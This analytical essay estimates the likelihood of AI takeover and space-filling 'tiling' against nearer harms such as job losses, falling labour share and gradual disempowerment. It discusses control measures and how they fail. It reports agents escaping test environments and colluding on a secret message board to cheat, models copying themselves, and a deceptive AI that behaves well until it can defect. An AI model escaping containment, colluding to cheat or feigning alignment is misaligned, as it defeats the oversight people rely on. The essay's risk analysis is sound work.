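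Soares gave rough odds for how the future would go under four kinds of control. The table shows them as percentages and combines his three best categories, which cover every outcome at least as good as filling space with the lives of fairly happy people of 2022.

| Who controls the future | Good or better | Mediocre, with much experience | Mediocre, with little or no experience | Worse than an empty universe |
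|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |
| Humans who never build advanced AI | 39% | 15% | 42% | 3% |
| Aliens with superintelligence aligned to their goals | 46% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI built by humans | Nearly 0% | 10% | 90% | Nearly 0% |

Soares calls these numbers unstable and off the cuff. The second row looks bleak mainly because he expects aliens or their AI to overrun humans without superintelligence. If that never happened, he would give those humans about an 82 per cent chance of one of his two best outcomes.

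Soares rates random aliens far above misaligned AI because evolution would have shaped them roughly as it shaped us. Evolution favors lineages that last over many generations, and in social species this can produce some concern for others. Developers instead reward AI for being capable. Soares gives the example of training an AI on games chosen because they seem to need intelligence, which he thinks is much less likely to produce anything like human values.

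That example fits current models poorly because they are trained on human writing, which gives Hanson's claim about inheritance more support than training on games would. Later training by reward could still shift their goals away from human ones.

The fragility argument also seems to prove too much. People's values differ, so if every small difference were fatal, giving the future to almost any other human would ruin it as well. Yudkowsky himself allows for a wider range of acceptable values in *In Praise of Boredom*, where he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities and suggests that we might befriend aliens who had evolved only these. Differences in values do most damage when one agent maximises its own values everywhere. The fear of a worthless universe therefore depends on the AI being a maximiser without rivals as well as having the wrong goal.

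### Could expansion spread suffering?

A universe of squiggles would at least contain no pain. Soares thinks misaligned AI has almost no chance of creating something worse than an empty universe, because the worst outcomes require minds that can suffer. He notes that aliens who shared some of our goals might therefore do more harm than an AI that shared none. An AI that learned human values slightly wrong could also do more harm. For example, if it wanted people to exist but did not care how they felt, it could fill space with miserable people.

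Suffering could also be a by-product, as it is in factory farming. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humans would be spared this because a mature superintelligence would have no use for them. That argument doesn't apply to minds the superintelligence could use. Bostrom warned of "mind crime", in which an AI simulates people in such detail that the simulations can suffer. An AI might also run its mines with controllers that learn from something like pain. With one controller at every star in 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, there would be about 250 billion of them for every person alive today. Whether they would feel anything is as uncertain as whether any AI would.

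Humans could spread suffering through space too, by taking farm animals with them or by creating digital minds that no law protects. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites an estimate by Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives priority to reducing suffering, that human-controlled AGI has only a 52 per cent chance of leading to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

### Facts and values

If researchers knew in advance that a training method would produce an unconscious squiggle-maker, Hanson and Moravec would have no more reason than Yudkowsky to welcome it, because it would have none of the traits they hope machines will inherit. Much of their disagreement with him is therefore about facts: whether AIs take on human values, whether one AI wins or many compete, and whether consciousness comes with intelligence.

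Other disagreements would remain. If the method produced varied, happy and conscious machines that gradually replaced humanity, Hanson could welcome them as descendants, while someone who wanted to conserve humanity would not. If it produced endless copies of one blissful moment, a person who cares only about how good experiences feel would be delighted, but Yudkowsky would consider the future lost. If it produced a thousand wonderful lives for every life of torment, some people would accept that outcome, while others would prefer a universe of squiggles.

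Experiments can help only with the factual questions, and so far they have tested only small parts of those. In the owl experiment at Anthropic, one model inherited a preference from another. Hanson's argument depends on AIs also inheriting the values of friendship and liberty, over many generations in which AIs increasingly design one another.

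## Why do some observers rate it less likely than other AI risks?

In the feared scenario, an AI takes control of Earth before it spreads through space, so the spread cannot be more likely than the takeover. People can accept this whether or not they expect catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely a takeover is and how far apart the two probabilities are.

### Multiplying the five steps

Suppose someone assigns the following invented figures to the five steps of the argument. Each figure is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have happened.

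| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 80% | 80% |
| Its goals reward unlimited resources | 30% | 24% |
| Humans lose control of it | 40% | 9.6% |
| It runs an industry that needs no humans | 70% | 6.7% |
| It spreads through space | 80% | 5.4% |

On these figures, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that humans lose control of a superintelligence with unlimited goals, and a 5.4 per cent chance that it spreads through space. The gap between the two risks would be wider if it included all losses of control, because humans could also lose control of a superintelligence with limited goals. If the chance of that were 20 per cent once such a system existed, it would add 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 11.2 percentage points. The total chance of losing control would then be 20.8 per cent, almost four times the chance of spread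 through space.

Other AI risks need far fewer steps. A criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails doesn't need a superintelligence, let alone one that has escaped control and built its own factories.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the steps in this kind of multiplication don't have to be independent, as long as each figure takes the earlier steps into account. It adds that the result covers only outcomes that involve the specified catastrophe. A full estimate also has to include outcomes that don't, such as those reached through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control over society as AI replaces them in its institutions.

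### How the multiplication can mislead

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" for when someone splits a prediction into many steps, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny overall probability. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists three ways such estimates can go wrong.

People may fail to imagine how the world would look if the earlier steps had already happened. Suppose someone is torn between two views of AI. On one view, each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance, and on the other each has a 10 per cent chance. Giving the two views equal weight, this person might put every step at 50 per cent and get 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. The correct calculation works out each view separately and then takes the average:

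(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 ≈ 29.5%

The two answers differ by a factor of nearly ten because the steps are correlated. If the first step happens, the first view becomes much more plausible, which raises the chance of the second step from 50 to 82 per cent.

The number of steps can also distort the result. Someone who is reluctant to rate any step above 90 per cent likely will get 59 per cent from five steps and 35 per cent from ten, even if both lists describe the same events. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one premise is false, because the same outcome could come about in another way.

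*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) acknowledges that multiplying many uncertain factors makes a low result almost inevitable. To show that the method can also give higher numbers, it applies the same seven events to the year 2100 and gets about 41 per cent, which requires the forecaster to assign the events an average probability of 88 per cent. Carlsmith adds that forecasting the conclusion directly has its own bias, because it can hide how many things have to happen.

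### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's own argument is a well-known example of the method. It concerns the period up to 2070, and each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that makes plans and understands how power would help it (65 per cent).
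2. There are strong incentives to build such systems (80 per cent).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth (95 per cent).

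The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith treats it as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He also has two general doubts about the argument that suggest the risk could be lower. The first is that the argument describes one very specific way the future could go, and such stories usually turn out wrong. The second is that most of the people he discusses it with are already worried about AI, which may bias his judgement.

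None of Carlsmith's six premises involves space. They don't require a maximiser either, because an AI that seized power to finish a limited job would satisfy them. To estimate the chance that an AI tiles the universe, one would have to multiply Carlsmith's 5 per cent by the chances that the AI wants unlimited resources, can run its own industry and spreads through space. If those chances were 30, 70 and 80 per cent, figures invented for illustration, the result would be about 0.8 per cent.

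In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but thought that number much too low. He used three steps instead of six and multiplied their probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent to get about 77 per cent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney kept all six steps and got 3.5 per cent. Using fewer steps helps to explain Soares's higher figure, but most of the difference comes from how hard he thinks it is to control an AI's goals.

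The calculation has also changed since Carlsmith made it, because companies now deploy AI agents that make and carry out plans, and METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. Someone who now regards his first two premises as certain, and keeps his other four figures, would get 9.9 per cent. Doubting that anyone will build such systems has become a weak reason for a low estimate, much weaker than doubting that the systems will seek power or expecting people to stop them.

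### AI as normal technology

The most developed sceptical account is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades and with people in control.

These observers distinguish inventing a method from turning it into a product, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations learn to use it. Electricity did not clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous,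 and for good reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

If this is right, the fourth step of the tiling argument will take a long time, because an industry that needs no humans would require changes in every mine, port and factory. People would also have longer to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow effects even if AI capabilities kept advancing quickly, so better models alone don't refute their prediction.

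However, slow adoption protects people only from an AI that gains power by being adopted. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change how they work. The same is true of an AI that escapes and copies itself. They propose resilience against attackers, which means strengthening the systems an attacker would target, and they expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI.

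#### Control without perfect goals

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without giving it exactly the right goals, by limiting what it can do. People can give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange during a crash.

They apply this to the paperclip story. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a convincing reply to the version in which an AI takes an order too literally, but less so to Yudkowsky's, in which the AI understands what people want and behaves well until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can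 address by examining a system's internal workings, using other AIs to look for deception, and relying on several layers of defence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions: that AI will not do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second matters here because a superintelligence that could persuade its guards to release it would not need to break into anything. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for perfect forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability comes from tools as well as brains, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI themselves. That comparison is fair while people control their tools, but not if the AI they use is working against them.

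Some observers who rate this risk as less likely leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious gap in any argument about AI takeover, because armies control weapons and might accept risks that a hospital would not.

#### Which parts have dated?

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved it. People still direct AI research, but "nowhere close" is no longer a good description after the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic fourteen months later.

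Their main argument still holds. They think self-improvement would not produce a superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are mostly outside the software. Faster research at one company is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital can change its procedures.

The guide also said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That looks too optimistic after the OpenAI evaluations in which hundreds of agents broke out of their test environments, because a leading company had every reason to contain its agents and failed. This doesn't prove that control is impossible, since better access controls might have kept the agents in, and investigators did find out what had happened.

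*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay's argument could still be correct.

### Would smaller disasters come first?

The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI could cause human extinction, and that he had paid more attention to the comparison than to the word "extinction". He quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects somewhat less intelligent and less hostile machines to appear long before any that could threaten humanity, and merely annoying ones to appear before those. Schneier concluded that people would see new dangers coming.

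If he is right, a takeover can happen only if people ignore or mishandle a series of warnings. Suppose there are five warnings, and each gives people a 30 per cent chance of fixing the problem. The chance that they fail all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. As before, these failures may be correlated. If competition leads companies to ignore the first warning, it will probably lead them to ignore the second.

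Carlsmith also expects warnings, which is one reason he gives his fourth premise only 65 per cent. He notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, perhaps too few. But he describes several ways in which this kind of correction could fail:

- AI could improve so quickly that people have no time to learn from one failure before the next.
- Careful developers could lose out to careless ones if safety is expensive.
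- A misaligned AI could behave well for years because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk.

A related argument is that people would have to get several decisions wrong. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call these decisions checkpoints. People could refuse to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, stop short of automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues consider most of these checkpoints weak because they come after a superintelligence exists. By then it might be able to earn money on financial markets or impersonate people to get what it needs. The first checkpoint is much stronger because people would make that decision before there was a superintelligence to influence them.

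By late 2026, the warning signs that Brooks predicted had begun to appear. Agents had escaped from test environments, and models had copied themselves between computers when researchers told them to. This supports his view that lesser dangers come first, but it gives less support to the hope that people will have plenty of time to respond. Claude models became far better at the Palisade copying test in nine months, and many governments take longer than that to pass a law.

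In 2023, Schneier agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan that runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. That claim looks particularly dated now that METR has found no bottleneck immediately ahead at Anthropic, though runaway AI may still require an unforeseen discovery.

### Are people the likelier danger?

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an opinion article in the technology publication VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) worries less about AI killing everyone than about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill one another. He doubts that AI would exterminate humanity because he believes any AI powerful enough to do so would be intelligent enough to value human existence. He also thinks that if such an AI did attack, people could fight back with similarly powerful AIs that remained on their side.

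The first reason assumes that intelligence brings good values, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. Even if today's models absorb some concern for people from human writing, more intelligence would not necessarily strengthen it. The second reason is better, because a single rogue system would have much more trouble taking over a world full of capable AIs than one in which it had no equals. But the AIs defending humanity would have to stay loyal. The agents in the OpenAI evaluations used their secret message board to help one another cheat, so people cannot assume that AIs will keep each other in check.

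Neither reason depends on AI being weak, so the rapid progress of 2026 doesn't refute either. Progress also makes Franzen's positive claim more plausible, because misuse requires only a capable AI and someone who wants to do harm, and both already exist.

However, the comparison has to be between harms of the same size. People will certainly misuse AI this year, but most misuse will kill nobody. Examples of fraud or propaganda don't show whether a terrorist with AI is more likely than a misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction. The two dangers also partly overlap, since someone might cause tiling by deliberately releasing an AI with instructions to copy itself and gather resources.

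Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version of Franzen's view, which they call the argument from human frailty. On this view, AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed or malice, and reducing those failings would deal with the extreme risks as well. They accept that many serious risks depend on human failings. But if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, including a failure to foresee what an AI would do, then the argument no longer separates misuse from takeover and amounts to the claim that people build AI.

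The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that who is in control matters less than how much power a superintelligence confers, whether on its user or on itself. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage in the hands of a dictator or a doomsday cult, so it is a mistake to conclude that AI will be safe because it won't go rogue. The potential for catastrophic misuse makes Franzen's worry more serious than he suggests, but it doesn't make tiling more likely, except in the unusual case of a user who wants the universe tiled.

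### What do AI researchers worry about?

Surveys of AI researchers seem to support the sceptics, but the results depend heavily on the question. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into categories by hand. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, described the results in October 2025.

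| Greatest worry | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Only about 3 per cent of the researchers gave the threat that out-of-control AI poses to human existence as their greatest worry. The last four categories add up to 10.4 per cent, but some answers may have fallen into more than one. Even by that broader count, most researchers' greatest worry was something else.

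This doesn't mean that they consider extinction improbable. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone might still name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is already happening. Another who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. Karanam says the answers are valuable as a record of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

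In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the mismatch suggests that many of the figures were rough impressions that shifted with the wording. Naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine, and this could inflate estimates of tiling too, since it is a particularly vivid story.

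The public is more worried. Franzen reports a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, dated 9 September 2026, in which 64 per cent thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. More, 80 per cent, expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Blue Rose is aligned with the Democratic Party, and a technology policy institute has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The poll came a day after a widely publicised resignation at Anthropic over the risk of extinction.

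None of these surveys asked whether AI would spread through space, so they don't provide an expert estimate of tiling.

### What do insiders expect?

Some people who build AI give high estimates. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then gave a personal estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade. Royle (2026) collected several other estimates in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out…*.

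| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | The future goes "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | "Not zero" |

These figures are hard to compare. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger's estimate looks similar to Hinton's but implies a higher risk, because it covers a third of the time. A 10 per cent risk in each of three decades would amount to 27 per cent over the full 30 years.

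Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody has a sound basis for such numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There are no comparable past events or precise models for AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but further measurements effectively ruled out an impact. Research might similarly show that the assumptions behind the paperclip story are false for the kinds of AI that people build.

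The objection applies to an estimate of a tenth of 1 per cent as much as to one of 10 per cent. In practice, people rely on comparisons, and their estimates depend largely on which comparison they choose. *AI is Both* contrasts two. If AI is a technology like cars or aviation, history suggests that society will suffer some accidents and then adapt. If it is more like a new intelligent species, the closest precedent is the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, which went badly for many other species. Nielsen suggests that professional training matters too. Physicists and chemists have learned how much power ordinary matter contains, while economists have learned how scarcity and cost slow things down.

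Nielsen also explains why the lack of a detailed, convincing story about takeover is weak evidence against it. Any plan a human can describe doesn't, by definition, take superhuman intelligence to discover. This is fair, but it makes the fear harder to test, because people who hold it no longer have to describe exactly what they expect.

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. These people have seen systems that outside sceptics have not, so their fears deserve more weight than general opinions about models. Still,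 these are employees' beliefs, and outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence.

These employees worry about the third step, losing control. If their reports persuaded someone to raise that step from 40 to 60 per cent in the invented calculation, the chance of losing control to a superintelligence that always wants more would rise from 9.6 to 14.4 per cent, and the chance of tiling from 5.4 to 8.1 per cent. Tiling would still be only 56 per cent as likely as that kind of takeover, because difficulty in controlling a model on Earth does not show whether it could build its own industry or would want to spread to other stars.

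## How does it compare with disruption that is already under way?

AI can do harm without leaving Earth or escaping human control. People already use it to write software, choose military targets and answer voters' questions, and researchers can count some of the results. There is therefore much better evidence for societal disruption, meaning harm or upheaval that AI causes as people use it, than for tiling. But researchers can rarely tell from a count of lost jobs or software flaws how much of the change is due to AI.

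### Missing office jobs

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute and the nonprofit RAISE US compared white-collar employment in the United States with its trend from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if that trend had continued. It has about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, or 4.5 per cent.

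White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs were never created. The researchers say that employers are failing to hire these workers rather than laying them off. That may help explain why unemployment was only 4.2 per cent in September 2026, a figure from UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026).

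The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The timing fits these causes well. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to almost 5 per cent in the year before April 2023, when AI models could do far less office work than they can now. The size of the gap also depends on the assumed trend. If the old trend would have slowed by 100,000 jobs a year after 2019 anyway, nearly half of the gap would disappear.

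In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with AI taking over routine tasks that companies used to give to beginners. But industries that adopt AI early, such as software, also tend to be the ones that hired most during the pandemic, which could also help explain the drop.

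Forecasts disagree even more. The Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million American jobs in five years, according to Associated Press' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they also think that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. In Chalfant's *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, says that companies would need time to reorganise before any large disruption appeared.

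### Labour's share of income

Another measure of AI's effect on workers is their share of the country's income. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of American domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The full-year figure will probably also be below 50 per cent, which has not happened in any other year since 1929. A different official measure stood at 52.9 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest since that series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026).

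US workers' share of GDP peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970, and most of the decline happened before companies had any AI that could replace office staff. Economists have blamed cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and the rise of a few very profitable companies. Elise Gould, an economist quoted in Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), says workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages.

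AI can also lower labour's share of income without replacing anyone. If a country earns 50 in wages and 50 in other income, and a boom in AI chips adds 4 to profits, the workers' share falls to 48 per cent although nobody has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Something like this may be happening, since corporate profits before tax rose by 23.4 per cent in a year. Competition could later shrink the chipmakers' profits and reverse part of the decline.

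### Software flaws, voting advice and a bombed school

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

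That steady share is less reassuring than it looks, because 1.4 per cent of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of last year's total would be fewer than 700. But the flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and companies can fix the ones that defenders find first. The count measures how fast people and AI are finding flaws, not how much money or data attackers have stolen or whether software is becoming less safe.

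In politics, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical voting questions before the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the website.

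A wrong answer about a deadline could keep someone from voting. The test did not measure how many people asked such questions, believed the answers and stayed home as a result. Finding out whether chatbots left voters worse informed would also require a comparison with what they would have learned from search engines, friends and local officials.

The most serious case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault,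 and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams can review targets at once, so that rate is not a measure of how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Human planners with the same outdated intelligence might have made the same mistake. It is therefore unclear what part AI played in the children's deaths.

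### A researcher who changed his mind

Problems of this kind persuaded Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, to worry about AI. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner at OpenAI, where he argued that OpenAI was being too cautious about GPT-2, an early language model. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) concludes that he was right for the wrong reasons, because GPT-2 was harmless only because it was so incompetent, and he had overlooked what better models might do.

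His main argument is about cost. A convincing scam email takes hours of research into the victim, so criminals save the effort for rich targets. If the research costs $200 in labour and one target in a hundred pays $5,000, the average target brings in $50 and the criminal loses $150 on each. If a model does the same research for $2, the criminal gains $48 on each and can go after everyone, even if the model is no better at deception than a person.

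Cheap labour changes surveillance in the same way, and it also removes a safeguard. People asked to spy on their neighbours for a government may refuse, or tell a journalist. Carlini expects a model would do neither. Autocrats have to keep some supporters happy, often 10 to 20 per cent of the population by his estimate, because they need people to enforce their rules and manage their money. If AI did that work, a much smaller group might be enough.

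Carlini places extinction on the same spectrum as these harms, but considers it less likely because it requires more capable systems that act without human oversight. Like Brooks, he expects lesser harms to come first, and he hopes people will respond with protections they can later extend.

In March 2025 he saw at least a 10 per cent chance that American unemployment would exceed 10 per cent within five years if nobody intervened. Unemployment is now 4.2 per cent, but the forecast has more than three years to run.

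### Losing influence without a revolt

Carlini's autocrat can ignore most people because he no longer needs their work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies, including democracies. They argue that gradual disempowerment could happen like this:

1. Companies and governments serve people's interests to a fair degree, but nothing guarantees that they will.
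2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply by being needed, because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI that does this work better and more cheaply removes the need.
4. Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones hand over more decisions.
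5. As people lose influence over the economy, they find it harder to defend their influence over politics and culture, and the reverse.
6. In the end, people cannot command enough resources to change the outcome, and perhaps not enough to feed themselves.

AI could cause disruption without plotting against anyone. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked, just as each employer who fills a vacancy with software may only want to save money.

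#### How the need for people protects them

Shops stock what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn their money by working. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to produce food and housing for people who could no longer pay. Wages might not fall early enough to serve as a warning. In an illustrative model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, while people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and collapse shortly before full automation.

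Expectations about AI could speed up the process. A student has little reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon have, and a company has little reason to train her. Fewer people would then know how to do the job, which would make AI look even more necessary. The decline in entry-level postings could be an early case of this, and it might reflect what employers expect AI to do soon rather than what it does now.

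States have often extended rights when they needed people. Conscripts have to be motivated, and a modern economy needs educated workers, which gave even authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan a reason to build schools. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken that protection, and a government that could predict every protest would have little reason to fear protests.

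Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that people could lose their political voice without falling into abject poverty, and that strong institutions might prevent that loss if they exist before the money arrives. This supports the paper's advice to pass the tax early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

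Culture has had a similar limit, because beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology harmful to humans could survive without human followers. Russ White, an internet engineer quoted by Imagining the Digital Future, considers the loss of thinking skills, social cohesion and dignity a more likely threat than physical extinction.

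#### Getting richer while losing control

People might not notice, because they could be better off than ever. Suppose people direct spending that starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while AI systems direct spending for their own purposes that starts at 1 and grows by 40 per cent a year.

| Year | Spending that people direct | Spending that AI directs | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
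| 0 | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 122 | 29 | 81% |
| 20 | 149 | 837 | 15% |

After 20 years, people have about 50% more to spend, but they direct less than a sixth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that even necessities become too expensive.

One possible remedy is for the state to tax AI and give the money to citizens. One objection is that this moves the problem instead of solving it, because people who live on state payments depend on the state completely, while the state no longer depends on them.

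The evidence that any of this has begun is weak. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American output as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, but in official figures the share going to workers' pay and benefits has been falling since 1970. Americans did not lose the vote as the share fell, so a moderate decline does not by itself take away political power. To detect the process, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring things statistics offices do not normally track, such as the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

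### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper on three types of intelligence explosion, raises the most important objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If people stop earning wages, that income goes to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are human. An owner can let AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits, so competition does not obviously force anyone to give AI property of its own. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group would gain enormously.

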